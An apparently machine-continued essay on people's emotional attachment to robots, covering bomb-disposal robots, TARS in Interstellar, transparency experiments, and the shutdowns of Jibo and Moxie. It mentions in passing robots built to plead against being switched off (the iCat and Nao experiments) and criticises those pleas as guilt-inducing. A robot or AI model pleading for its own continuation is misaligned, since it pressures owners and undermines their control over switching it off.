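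A soldier with no feelings for the robot could have made the same run for other reasons. According to the same article, insurgents captured robots for their own use. One army team leader told Carpenter that when a robot got stuck or lost its connection, somebody might have to recover it. A team that has lost its robot may also have to send a person to the next bomb. Jed said that after a robot blew up, he was "one step closer" to having to get out of the truck himself.

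The opposite worry is that a team might hold back a favourite robot and expose a person instead, or send a robot less suited to the job. IEEE Spectrum's *Soldiers can get emotionally attached to robots* raised this worry when Carpenter's dissertation came out, and Carpenter has encouraged it. In *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*, she told PBS that emotional attachment to something "will affect your decision-making". Her own interviews don't support so strong a claim. The operators reported that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions, and one said that robots were there because they were expendable. Sandry, who had read the same news coverage, found no evidence that teams were protecting their favourites.

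Elly's operator came closest to admitting that danger to the robot had ever influenced him, answering "yes and no" when asked. He would always send the robot before a person, but he didn't want to lose a machine whose quirks he had spent months learning. That is a reason to risk another robot instead of Elly, but it has little to do with thinking that Elly would mind.

These are the operators' own reports, and members of a profession that prides itself on protecting people are unlikely to tell an interviewer that they put a robot first. Mission records would be better evidence. The worry would have some support if the records showed that teams held a robot back more often the longer they had worked with it, even when it was the best one for the job. Researchers would still have to distinguish affection for the robot from reluctance to learn a new set of controls.

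## A film robot with adjustable settings: TARS

Neither the Talon nor the lamp AUR could talk. It is harder to remember that a robot is a machine when it talks and jokes, because most of what people hear from it sounds human. Sandry's model for such a robot is TARS, part of the crew in the film *Interstellar* (2014), in which a few people fly into deep space to find a way of saving humanity.

TARS does not look like any living thing. Its body is made of four tall oblong blocks, which it rearranges to suit the task, and the outer two can divide to form something like arms. It has no face and a rather flat voice. It was a military robot before it joined the mission.

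### Two scenes

During lift-off, TARS jokes that the crew will make good slaves for its robot colony. Another crew member explains that TARS has a humour setting to help it fit in with its unit. TARS offers to flash a light whenever it is joking. It then tells Cooper, the pilot, that he can use the light to find his way back after TARS blows him out of the airlock, and waits a moment before flashing it. Cooper asks what the humour setting is, and when TARS answers 100%, he tells it to lower the setting to 75%.

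Later the crew consider sending TARS into a black hole to collect data, knowing it would be very unlikely to return. Cooper is moved and asks whether TARS would do this for them. TARS answers that a robot has to do anything Cooper says. When Cooper suggests that its light must be broken, TARS replies that it isn't joking and flashes the light. The plan goes ahead near the end of the film. Dr Brand, the other surviving crew member, protests that Cooper can't ask TARS to do this, and Cooper says that nobody has to ask a robot. TARS tells Brand that they had intended this and that it is the only chance of saving the people on Earth.

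Unlike the iCat, which begged to stay on, TARS states the situation without trying to make anyone feel guilty. Sandry also likes the humour setting, because each time Cooper changes it, it reminds him and the audience that a person can tune TARS's personality. The film mentions settings for honesty, discretion and trust as well. She thinks such reminders are more necessary with TARS than with a bomb-disposal robot, because humour is a very human way of getting on with people and a crew could become friends with TARS just by working with it.

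The light doesn't settle whether TARS was joking in the black hole scene. TARS may have to obey, and may have flashed the light only to show that it works, or it may have been joking and could have refused. Sandry allows both readings and notes that TARS's honesty setting is only 90%. The ambiguity is good screenwriting, but a real robot would need a signal that it couldn't use as part of the joke.

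### Levinas, Ihde and the "technological other"

For philosophical support, Sandry turns first to Levinas, who held that one person can never fully understand another in their own terms. If I make sense of you by comparing you with myself, I leave out whatever in you is not like me. Levinas called this difference alterity. Sandry develops from it a view of communication in which two parties have to stay open to what is different about each other, but don't have to become alike or exchange precise information.

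Levinas had only human beings in mind. The philosopher Don Ihde extended the idea to technology, arguing that people sometimes meet a machine as a "quasi-other", something they treat somewhat as they would treat a person. His examples range from serious comparisons, such as treating a computer's intelligence as human-like, to a harmless fondness for an object.

Sandry thinks "quasi-other" may still imply that the machine is a lesser human. She prefers to see TARS as a technological other in its own right, which people should treat differently from a human but still respect and value as a member of the team. This change of wording has some practical use. TARS has no face and a dull voice compared with a person, but someone who drops that comparison is more likely to ask what a machine made of four movable blocks can do that nobody else on board can.

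The argument from Levinas doesn't fully apply to robots. Another person is beyond my understanding partly because they have a point of view that I can't occupy. A robot can baffle its user without having any point of view, and its engineers may understand it quite well. The argument is still a good reason for users to pay attention to how a robot perceives and fails, rather than assume that it does so as they would.

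### Sandry's proposal

Sandry concludes from these examples that all real robots, whatever their form, should communicate clearly that they are machines. A well-designed robot should also not appear able to die, in the sense of losing its personality and memories instead of having them saved. She makes an exception where death is part of the design, as with the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet that dies if its owner neglects it.

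She expects some designers to object that admitting a robot is a machine will weaken people's connection with it. She answers that the admission helps people remember what the machine is good at, and that their obligations to it differ in kind and degree from those they have to people and animals. She does not say what these obligations are.

The part about death should apply only if somebody has saved the robot's memories. Sandry suggests that the ship might hold a copy of TARS's, but nobody in the scenes she discusses mentions one. If a home robot has no backup but gives the impression that nothing can happen to it, its owner may agree to an erasure that would have been harmless with a copy. The iCat experimenters misled people in the opposite way, by telling them that the switch would destroy a personality that the robot had never developed. It would be safer to require that a robot give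 an accurate impression of what switching it off would destroy.

### Respecting a robot that has to obey

Cooper's answer to Brand is close to Bryson's view that a robot is a servant whose opinion the owner needn't ask. Brand talks as if sending TARS could wrong it. TARS has to obey, but that doesn't show whether Cooper or Brand is right. If TARS minded being destroyed, building it to be unable to refuse would make the order worse. Its reassuring words to Brand would be poor evidence of consent, because it couldn't have refused.

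People can still respect what an obedient robot can do. Cooper's order sets the goal, but TARS has to work out how to reach it. It tells Brand that people on Earth might be saved if it can find a way to transmit the data. A crew that valued TARS would weigh the data against the loss of a useful machine, but respecting its agency also means asking what it expects to accomplish inside the black hole, and reconsidering the plan if it expects to accomplish very little.

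Obedience does remove one source of information, though. When a colleague who could refuse agrees to a plan, their agreement is some evidence that the plan is good. TARS would agree to a bad plan too, so the crew have to ask for its estimate separately, and with its honesty set to 90% they can't entirely rely on the answer.

### Does a setting remind people?

Adjusting TARS's personality should remind Cooper that TARS is a robot, since he cannot turn down a human colleague's sarcasm by 25%.

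However, people who adjust an AI's personality may feel closer to it. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 169 people in Britain and the United States who had customised chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.ai. Many described a joint creative process that strengthened their sense of ownership and control, and the researchers think this process may make the relationship more personal. Some had wanted to choose how human the AI seemed, and such a setting could make it seem more human or less. The researchers warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which users feel in charge of a system whose limits a company still sets.

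These answers don't show that customising made anyone believe in a mind. The survey had no comparison group, and one question presupposed a relationship by asking how customising affected "your relationship" with the AI. Owners can also feel attached to a car they have modified. But the survey does give some reason to doubt that adjustable settings reliably create distance between a user and a machine. Skjuve and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had customised an AI were more forgiving when it failed, a tendency that could lead a spaceship's crew to trust a robot too much.

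Lowering TARS's humour setting might have an effect simply because TARS would joke less. *Dobby* (2023) describes a slightly sarcastic robot tour guide that ran on the language model GPT-4. People rated their emotional attachment to it at 4.65 on a seven-point scale, against 2.09 for a version that couldn't hold a conversation. The two versions differed in much more than sarcasm, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to the jokes. One joke was about the robot having a breadboard (a board for trying out circuits) instead of a motherboard, so a robot can be funny while mentioning that it is a machine.

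To test the effect of the reminder alone, researchers would have to give two groups equally sarcastic robots and let only one group see and change the setting.

Other kinds of adjustment teach people more about how a robot works. *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated robot whose every behaviour had a visible trigger, such as a person coming into view, and an action that followed. Programming these behaviours in a visual editor improved people's knowledge of how the robot worked, and people with more knowledge were better at reaching the goal of the interaction. There were also signs that anthropomorphism reduced success. Cooper learns from his dial that TARS has a humour level, but nothing about how it chooses what to do.

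### Arguing with Cozmo

Even a successful reminder might change what people say about a robot without changing how they act towards it. In *Mind in the Machine*, Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018) had 49 students choose between two options with advice from Cozmo, a small robot made by Anki. In one task the students picked the colour or design of clothing they preferred, and in the other they picked the price tag with the bigger discount. In seven out of ten trials, Cozmo recommended the option the student had not chosen, and the student could then switch or keep their choice.

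During the sessions, students challenged Cozmo, protested, and argued with it. In a questionnaire afterwards about its mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, they were reluctant to say it had a mind. Lefkeli and colleagues conclude that the students did perceive a mind in Cozmo and that people may hide such thoughts when a researcher asks.

That explanation is possible, but the media equation offers a simpler one. The students may have behaved socially out of habit and then answered the questionnaire truthfully. Before meeting Cozmo, 34 of them had rated what they expected of a robot on a ten-point scale, giving 6.65 for planning and acting and 3.29 for sensing and feeling. Low ratings for feeling afterwards would fit what they already thought. The paper also doesn't report how many students argued, and the study didn't compare the robot with, say, a screen that gave the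 same bad advice.

The main experiment also had problems. The researchers tried to vary how much agency and feeling Cozmo displayed, but they failed to vary agency, because students credited the robot with plenty of it in every condition. Students changed more of their clothing choices when Cozmo displayed more feeling (p < .05), but the degrees of freedom reported for that test don't fit a sample of 49.

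*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) suggests that such gaps may also arise because people attribute mental capacities to a robot automatically but hold back when a direct question makes them think about it. When the researchers measured mind perception indirectly, through the explanations people expected from a robot, it was high even for the least human-looking one.

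Sandry could count the Cozmo students as a success. They treated the robot as a partner worth arguing with and still said that it had little or no mind, which is roughly what tempered anthropomorphism would look like. But if social reactions are automatic, someone might rate a robot's mind at almost nothing and still hesitate to switch it off when it pleads. A good test of a reminder should therefore measure people's behavior as well as their questionnaire answers.

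### Robots that display their workings

A robot could also remind people that it is a machine by showing them what is happening inside it. Bryson's design rules include this kind of openness, and *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested a version of it with R5, a small tracked robot that searches a space for people. A screen showed the robot's six "drives", which have different priorities and include roaming, avoiding obstacles and sleeping to save its battery, and highlighted whichever was active. In one experiment 45 people watched a video of the robot, and in another 55 adults watched it live at a science centre. About half the participants in each experiment saw the display. Everyone then explained what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who didn't know who had seen the display marked the answers.

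| Result | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Video: accuracy of explanation (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Video: said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% |
| Live: accuracy of explanation (0 to 6) | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Live: said the robot was thinking | 46% | 56% |

The display clearly helped people understand R5, though some still badly misunderstood it. One viewer with a science or engineering degree thought that R5 might be about to throw something into a bucket. In the video experiment, the display made people more inclined to say that the robot was thinking (p = .05), while the difference in the live experiment could easily be chance (p = .50). Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to make people less inclined to say this. They suggest that people assume getting around a room is easy, and are surprised by how many steps it takes. People can say that a machine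 is "thinking" without believing it has feelings, and the display hardly changed their ratings of R5's intelligence.

*Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence from a pilot study with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. The study found preliminary signs that people credit Pepper with more agency when the robot displays its goals.

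The effect may be stronger when a robot describes its workings in the first person. In *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023), 51 people laid a virtual table with Pepper. For 33 of them, Pepper also "thought aloud" in an altered voice, with rainbow-coloured lights marking these remarks, much as TARS's light is supposed to mark jokes. When asked to put a knife in the wrong place, it might say to itself that it didn't want to disappoint the person. Pepper's animacy rating rose from 3.20 to 3.76 on a five-point scale in the group that heard these remarks, and only from 3.46 to 3.51 in the other group. The comparison is imperfect because many people dropped out of that other group.

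Pepper looked up a prepared sentence for each event, so its remarks didn't come from a wish to please, even if they seemed to. In one of them, it said that it was a robot and that the knife could never hurt it. Pepper still seemed more alive overall, whatever effect that line had.

A display that exposes a robot's mistakes can make people more critical of it. For *Should robots display what they hear?*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) recorded visitors at a Paris science museum talking to a Pepper robot whose tablet showed a transcript of what its speech recognition had picked up. As a conversation went on, people looked more at the tablet and less at the robot's head and gestures. In two exchanges the researchers analysed closely, people accepted something Pepper said or did until they read the transcript, saw that it had misheard them, and decided its action had been a mistake. The transcript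 helps someone who needs to catch errors, but it also interrupts exchanges that were going well enough, such as a handshake.

Telling people what a robot lacks has had a much clearer effect than showing them what it does. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) tested 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9. Each child spent about 12 minutes with the robot Nao, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times. She told half the children facts about Nao, such as that the story had been put into its computer beforehand. To the other half, she made unrelated remarks of the same length, for instance about dragons and wizards in fairy tales.

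On five-point scales, the explanations cut the children's ratings of Nao's animacy from 2.95 to 1.79 and of its similarity to themselves from 2.74 to 1.89. Closeness to Nao hardly changed (3.89 against 3.75, p = .24), which is good evidence against the worry that candour ruins the connection, at least for a first meeting. Trust fell from 4.33 to 3.89. But the researchers defined trust as belief in another's benevolence and honesty, and children have little reason to think a robot benevolent.

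Some of the effect may come from children repeating what an adult had just told them. It is still striking compared with the Seattle experiment, where most children credited Robovie with feelings despite an adult's dismissive remark. Robovie contradicted that remark, whereas Nao never claimed to have feelings and the children heard 14 explanations. Repeating the explanations during the meeting may matter, since *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found that presenting a robot as having more or less of a mind affected people's perceptions in virtual settings but not in real ones.

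Candour doesn't always reduce people's trust in a robot. In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, people trusted and accepted a robot more when its behaviour was easier to read and it explained itself. An explanation of a robot's actions gives people reason to rely on it, whereas a list of the capacities it lacks is mostly a reason for caution.

Sandry's rule that robots should communicate their machine nature therefore covers both showing a robot's goals and stating what it lacks. Showing goals can improve teamwork while making the robot seem more like a thinker. Statements about what the robot lacks reduce over-attribution, but it matters who makes them. van Straten and colleagues had a person make them, partly because a robot that explains its own lack of self-awareness sounds self-aware. TARS has this problem when it tells Cooper to remember that it is a robot, because the reminder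 also sounds tactful.

### What a film can establish

Fiction can suggest designs that engineers then test. For *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond*, Sripada and Warrier (2025) built a 25-centimetre robot with TARS's four-part body. It walks, and it rolls at about half a metre per second, but so far only on flat ground and attached to a cable. They had to replace the film's flat feet with curved ones because a robot rolling on flat feet loses its momentum at the first step.

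Their robot has TARS's body but not its personality, so the experiment tests only the movement. The film isn't evidence about the personality, because its writers decided both what TARS says and how the crew respond. A real crew might find the jokes unbearable after a month, or stop noticing the settings. Even in the story the reminders only partly work, since Cooper lowered the humour himself and is still moved when TARS may have to go into the black hole.

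The scenes are more useful for making a design concrete enough to argue about. For example, the problem with a joke light is easier to see once TARS has used it to tell a joke. But films also shape what people expect of real robots, and Hindemith and colleagues warn that these expectations can lead users to give a robot input it can't handle. Someone who knows robots mainly from TARS may expect a real one to understand sarcasm or realise that an order was a joke.

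## Jibo and other home robots switched off by their makers

The crew in *Interstellar* decide for themselves whether to give up TARS, but people who buy a talking home robot may never get that choice, because the robot may need servers that its maker can shut down. This happened to the owners of Jibo, which its maker had promoted as "one of the family".

### The robot that "could live forever"

Jibo was 28 centimetres tall and stayed where its owner put it. Its tapered body could twist and lean, and its rounded head had a screen that usually showed a single eye. It told jokes, took photographs, gave reminders and recognised faces. The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal founded the company that made Jibo, which took preorders in 2014 and shipped the first robots in September 2017 for about $900 each.

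According to Sandry, the original promotional video presented Jibo as somewhere between a family's things, such as its car and toothbrush, and the family itself. People in the video thank the robot and wish it goodnight. Yet Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on the prototype, said in a 2017 interview that the team had wanted from the start to remind people that Jibo was a robot.

Sandry thinks much of the design worked against this aim. The designers seem to have relied on a somewhat machinelike voice to remind people that Jibo was a machine, but its face and body were more expressive than its voice. It blinked, crinkled its eye, turned towards people and dipped its head to look sad. It also purred when someone petted it, according to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*. Its touchscreen might have reminded people that they were using a device, but the videos barely emphasised it. Jibo's answers were also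 unpredictable. For example, it said something different each day when asked what it had dreamt last night. Sandry points out that people associate unpredictability with living things more than with machines, and don't usually expect machines to dream.

Sandry's analysis shows that Jibo's maker gave people conflicting cues about whether to see the robot as a machine. Jibo joked about having no hands, but in another promotional clip it said that it didn't feel like a robot. Sandry worked from marketing and press coverage, so she couldn't tell how many owners forgot that Jibo was a machine.

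Pieraccini also said that Jibo "could live forever". Its personality and the information it had collected were in cloud storage, so the company could move them to a new Jibo when the old one stopped working. This seems to satisfy Sandry's rule that a robot should not appear able to die. But Jibo could keep going this way only as long as somebody paid for the storage and kept making Jibos.

### Jibo's goodbye

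Jibo's maker failed about a year after the first deliveries, although it had raised $73 million in venture capital, according to *Jibo's goodbye* (Meekins, 2019). Amazon's Echo speaker answered many of the same questions for nearly $700 less. "We got cute, and we were on the way to useful," Rich Sadowsky, Jibo's former head of security and privacy, said in Xconomy's *Jibo's Last Dance, and the Social Robot's Hope for the Afterlife*. An investment firm bought the company's assets in late 2018.

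That summer, dozens of former employees had returned to the office for a long weekend to work out how Jibo should say goodbye. They thought about moving its personality to owners' phones, but this was too much work for volunteers. They also considered releasing the software so that owners could run the robot, but Sadowsky objected that owners would have to keep hackers out themselves. The group settled on a short speech and a dance, which were simple enough to store on the robot.

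In early 2019, Jibo began telling its owners that its servers would soon shut down and that their interactions with it would then be limited. It thanked them for having it around and suggested that they might one day tell a more advanced robot that Jibo said hello. Then it tilted its head back and spun round.

This was much more honest than Nao's plea to stay on. It gave the real cause, told owners what to expect and didn't ask them for anything that would interfere with their control of the machine. Jibo still expressed an invented feeling when it said it had enjoyed their time together, but the company gained nothing by it. The timing was worse than the wording, because hundreds of robots may have received the update before word came that the decision to close the servers wasn't final and the company withdrew the update. Some families heard a farewell from a robot that was still working,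 and others never heard one.

Christal White, an owner in Texas, had found Jibo increasingly irritating because it interrupted her conference calls, and she and her husband had talked about moving it to an empty guest bedroom. Then Jibo announced the closure. "My heart broke," she said in a Taipei Times report, comparing it to an annoying dog that you realise you loved all along. Another owner, Kenneth Williams, valued Jibo for its personality but took the news more calmly. "I didn't cry or anything," he said in The Verge Today. Reporters tend to look for owners with strong feelings, so these two may not be typical. White's reaction suggests that how much people use a robot doesn't reliably predict how they will feel about losing it. She may also have minded that the decision was no longer hers.

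Gizmodo's *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye* expected the closure to affect mainly the functions that resembled Amazon's Alexa, such as answering simple questions. Speech and movement stored on the robot could survive, and so could the farewell. Jibo then got a reprieve from a company called NTT Disruption, which was keeping it alive, according to a July 2020 headline reposted in the forum thread *Social robot Jibo does one last dance before its servers shut down*. That reprieve also ended. A note on a repost of DeGeurin's *I love you… goodbye* (2024) mentions a blog post titled "Jibo is dead (again)" by Bartneck, who led the iCat experiment.

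### Moxie

Embodied, a US company, launched the robot Moxie in 2020 to help children practise social skills such as taking turns. Moxie was about 35 centimetres tall, had a screen for a face, and adapted to a child's interests and earlier conversations. In December 2024, Embodied announced that an investor had pulled out at the last minute and that Moxie would probably stop working within days.

Parents had to tell their children about the closure, and Embodied's *Closing FAQs* offered them a letter to help explain it in an age-appropriate way. The letter came from the "Global Robotics Lab", the organisation in Moxie's fictional backstory. Such a letter can be gentle, but it also continues the fiction when the child may need to hear that Moxie is a machine and isn't suffering. Embodied had no staff left to help if the conversation went badly.

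Videos of distressed children soon appeared online. One child wailed, "I don't want her to leave," according to an MIT Technology Review story excerpted by Longreads (2026). A parent hoped the company would give families "a couple days to say goodbye". In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's announcements and users' reactions online. They found that the lack of a planned ending left parents to do the emotional and technical work. They contrast this with the care that companies often put into a robot's first days with a family. Not every child grew attached. Inc. Russia describes two brothers in New York, one who liked telling Moxie about Minecraft and his toy collection, and another who was annoyed by its slow replies and its trouble with his speech.

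Embodied's answers to parents look different beside later events, as Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, Inc. Russia and the next owner, Moxie Robots, describe them:

| Parents' question | Embodied's answer in December 2024 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| When will Moxie stop? | Probably within days | The servers ran until 30 January 2025 |
| Can it work without the company's cloud? | No | Some owners could run a replacement server at home |
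| Can we have a refund? | No, but recent buyers might get priority if the company sold its assets | The next owner accepted no liability for Embodied's terms |
| What happens to our data? | Deletion, or transfer to a buyer | The next owner said it had not received the data |
| Will another company take over? | Possibly | One did in 2025, and it later closed too |

The replacement server was OpenMoxie, an open-source project by Embodied's technical director. It ran on an owner's computer and kept features such as daily missions and reading activities working. Owners had to install a final update, which could take up to an hour according to the *OpenMoxie Release* letter, before the company's servers closed. A family that had put the silent robot away in December could easily have missed the update.

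Four years earlier, Embodied had given a different impression of how much the robot depended on the cloud. *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (2020) describes a robot that processed information on the device and used the cloud "only ... when needed". This may have been accurate, since the passage is about how Moxie sensed its surroundings and kept raw video private. But a robot can process video by itself and still need a server to hold a conversation, so a buyer who wants to know what will still work after a closure has to ask about each function.

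### Aibo, and other companies in trouble

Sony's first robot dog, Aibo, went out of use more gradually. Sony sold Aibos from 1999 to 2006 and stopped repairing them in 2014. They did not need Sony's servers to run, so those in good condition kept working. Owners could send broken ones to A-Fun, a small company of former Sony engineers, which often had to take parts from other Aibos because nobody made new parts. From 2015, Kofukuji, a Buddhist temple in Chiba prefecture near Tokyo, held funerals for Aibos before they were taken apart for parts.

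Japanese temples hold services for dolls and worn-out sewing needles as well as for robots, so a robot's funeral doesn't prove that the mourners think it was conscious. The ceremony lets an owner give thanks and let go, and the parts then keep another owner's Aibo working. Unlike Moxie's families, Aibo owners could also decide for themselves when to stop repairing their robots.

More robot makers have failed since Moxie's closure. Aldebaran, the company behind Nao and Pepper, collapsed in 2025. According to Six Degrees of Robotics, it was unclear at the time what support its customers would get. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy that December, but *Roomba bites the dust* (Liebergall, 2025) reported that customers' vacuum cleaners should still work. Whether a robot keeps working after its maker fails depends on how much of it runs on remote servers.

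### The switch that the owner doesn't hold

Sandry asked whether people can respect a robot's agency while remembering its off-switch. For Jibo and Moxie, the company's control of the servers mattered more than the switch on the robot. An owner could turn the robot off at night and on again in the morning, but only while the company kept its servers running. Remembering the off-switch could even give an owner false confidence that the robot can always be switched on again.

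DeGeurin explains that companies increasingly sell robots as services because each question to a robot like Moxie costs the company money for computing. Customers then depend on the company to keep the service going. Moxie's owners had bought the body outright, but Embodied's terms let the company end the service at any time without notice, so owners had no guarantee that the robot would keep talking.

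A service closure can also amount to erasure. When Moxie Robots relaunched the product in 2025, it warned families that they would start as new customers and that Moxie would not remember their child or past conversations. The child loses as much as if a technician had wiped the robot's memory. The two events differ as long as a copy of the data exists, because a new operator could restore it, but owners may be unable to find out whether a copy exists or to obtain it.

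### Why a replacement may not do

Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. The word "the" is one type, and each "the" on this page is a token of it. The distinction goes back to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, and Arnold and Scheutz's *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity* applies it to robots. Moxie, a mass-produced model, is a type, and the individual Moxie that has stored information about a particular boy's toy collection is a token.

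A manufacturer can replace a robot with another of the same type, which is usually enough for a vacuum cleaner. But Arnold and Scheutz mention Roomba owners who wanted their own damaged machine back rather than an identical working one, as some soldiers did with their bomb-disposal robots. A social robot gives its owner more reasons to feel this way. It may have learned how someone likes to be helped out of the bath, and its scratches are evidence that this particular robot was there when something happened.

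The right solution depends on why the owner values the robot. If the owner mainly values what it has learned, copying its memory into a new body preserves most of that. This is how Jibo was supposed to live forever. Copying doesn't help an owner who values the object that sat in the kitchen for years. That owner wants a repair, even one that uses parts from other robots, as Aibo's did. A family that reconnected its old Moxie to the relaunched service would have had the familiar body but none of its memory.

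Arnold and Scheutz want designers to prepare people for replacement. They recommend passing important history on to a successor, warning owners that their reaction to a loss may be stronger than they expect, and being careful about letting a robot describe its damage in the first person. They also think designers should perhaps try to prevent grief over a damaged robot when an identical one has the same knowledge, because an owner who grieves in that case misunderstands what the robot is. This is right if the owner believes the robot suffered. But someone who knows exactly how the robot works can still prefer the original without being mistaken, just as they might prefer their grandmother's watch to a better copy.

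### What research on endings has found

*Death of a Robot* (Carter and colleagues, 2020) compared how people mourn robots online with how they mourn people, animals and other objects. The robots were the home robots Jibo and Kuri and NASA's Mars rover Opportunity. The researchers removed identifying details from Twitter messages and asked participants whether each was about a person, an animal, a robot or another object. Participants labelled most of the messages as being about people. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) adds, in its summary of the study, that most messages about the robots addressed them as "you" or called them "he" or "she".

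The result shows that people use the language of human mourning for robots, but not that they grieve as deeply as they would for a person or believe a mind has gone. Public farewells follow conventions, and some are partly jokes. Without the identifying details, "Rest well, you did a great job" could be about anyone, so readers would naturally guess a person.

Kamino and colleagues, whose work Oberlender and Erel also summarise, used interviews to study robot repair. In 2024, after studying owners and companies that sell and repair robots, they concluded that a repair reflects the owner's relationship with the robot as well as restoring its function. In a later study they found that owners often spoke of "treatment" and "hospitalization". Companies had responded by sending constant updates on a robot's progress and offering funerals for robots they couldn't repair. These practices respect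 owners' attachment in a practical way without requiring anyone to claim that the robot is ill, but they also let companies profit from that attachment.

Researchers disagree more about what makes these losses unusual than about whether they hurt. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes the grief as comparable to bereavement, but notes that mourners may get little sympathy because their grief isn't socially recognized. It also describes such separations as abrupt, unannounced, irreversible and simultaneous for all users. That description is too strong for the robots here, because Jibo's owners had a warning, and both Jibo and Moxie came back for a time. Their families faced uncertainty as well as loss, because they couldn't know whether to say goodbye or wait.

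Uncertainty also matters in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of discussions in five Reddit communities for users of AI companions. Users' reactions depended on whether they thought the loss was final, who they thought had caused it, and whether they saw the companion as separate from the company's technology. Someone who thinks the "real" companion still exists behind a bad update may try to get it back, while someone who thinks it has gone may grieve. These users had lost chatbots, but a child whose Moxie has gone silent could also wonder whether the companion still exists, and the robot's body would be a daily reminder.

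### What makers could do

Running the robot locally would prevent most of the damage. Aibo and the Roomba show that a robot can outlast its maker's support if its main functions don't need a server. Local operation is harder for a robot that converses, because the best language models need more computing power than a small robot can hold, and better hardware would raise its price. A maker could still guarantee a reduced mode, in which the robot recognises the family, moves and tells stored stories. Sadowsky's worry about hackers remains, since an unsupported robot with a camera in a child's bedroom is a security risk, which is a reason to let the robot run offline.

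Letting owners export the robot's memory would protect what they can't replace by buying another robot. *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) describes European rights to erase and transfer personal data as progress, but argues that they fall well short of letting people move on freely. A file of a child's conversations is also of little use unless another robot can read it, so makers would need to publish the format.

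Export also raises privacy problems. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that keeping a robot's data indefinitely exposes the user and can preserve outdated assumptions about them. Privacy can also conflict with preserving the robot's memory, as it did when Moxie was relaunched. Parents had good reason to be glad that a new company hadn't received their children's conversations, but this was also why the robot couldn't remember the children. The original company could have protected both privacy and memory by giving parents a copy of the conversations before it closed and then deleting its own.

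A notice period costs a healthy company little, but a bankrupt one may be unable to provide it. Embodied ended up giving families about seven weeks, after telling them to expect days. A law requiring three months' notice wouldn't by itself pay for three months of servers. The money would have to be set aside beforehand, for instance in a fund the maker pays into with every sale. The same applies to refunds. Makers could also deposit the server software with a third party, who would release it if the company closed, so owners wouldn't depend on a departing engineer's goodwill. Failure is common enough to justify such planning. HRI Podcast's *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (2021) describes Jibo's company, which failed, as having done everything right, with the people, the money and a Time magazine cover.

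Planned endings are the cheapest remedy. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that no major companion platform had deliberately designed one, and Cagiltay and colleagues propose a guided farewell for robots like Moxie. A good farewell would give the date and the reason, tell the family what will still work, and let the child finish what they were doing with the robot. The robot shouldn't say that it is sad or afraid, since the child can't do anything about that. The farewell should also wait until the decision is final. Jibo's farewell came from volunteers after the company had laid off most of its staff, and it reached only some of the robots. A company that writes the farewell while it still has staff, and stores it on every robot in advance, can choose more carefully when to deliver it.

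## Designing the off-switch: a robot arm and humanoids in the home

Jibo's owners faced a permanent shutdown, but most robots that are switched off are later switched back on. Even an ordinary shutdown can upset people if the robot's body collapses. Oberlender and Erel found this with an industrial arm that had no face or voice and almost no history with the people who turned it off.

### An arm that collapses and an arm that folds

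The arm, a Cyton Gamma 1500 with seven joints, stood on a table at Reichman University in Israel. Forty undergraduates, half of them women, each sat in front of it and sorted screws into a box, long ones on the right and short ones on the left. The researcher told them that the arm was collecting data as part of its training in sorting. While they worked, the arm leaned towards the screws, swept from side to side as if scanning them, and bobbed between the screws and the student. An operator triggered these movements in the same order for everyone.

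After about two minutes of sorting, the researcher asked the student to press the power switch to "prevent overheating". For half of the students, all the motors lost power together and the arm collapsed, which is how robots typically shut down. For the other half, the arm slowly and smoothly curled inwards until it had folded up, before the motors switched off. An animator and an expert on human-robot interaction had designed this movement to look like falling asleep.

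The students then rated the arm and described the experience in their own words. Of the 20 who saw it collapse, 17 used words related to death, such as "lifeless" or "dying". Of the 20 who saw it fold, only three described the shutdown negatively, one of them because she briefly thought the arm had broken. The other 17 described the arm as, for example, resting, going to sleep or returning to its place. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001).

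One student called the collapse "tragic" and "kind of sad". Another found it a bit aggressive and thought the robot looked helpless. Eighteen of the 20 who saw the collapse wanted a different movement, and their suggestions closely resembled the folding, which they had not seen. In the other group, only four wanted a change or thought the arm should not move at all.

Some of this language is weaker evidence of anthropomorphism than it seems. People call a phone "dead" when its battery is empty, and saying that an arm looked as if it was dying describes its appearance. Oberlender and Erel conclude that all 40 students anthropomorphized the movement, but one of them said only that the arm had "returned to its home area", which could also describe a printer head. The researchers also acknowledge that students may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Still, people don't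 say that a phone with an empty battery looks helpless, so the collapse did disturb at least some of the students.

The ratings are harder for a designer to interpret:

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Power cut at once | Arm folded first |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 2.68 | 3.09 |
| Likeability | 3.49 | 3.84 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.05 | 3.61 |

The gentler shutdown made the arm seem more likeable and intelligent, but also more alive. The evidence is moderate. The paper reports p < .01 for animacy and intelligence, but its test statistics correspond to about .02 in the usual two-sided test. The difference in likeability is borderline significant.

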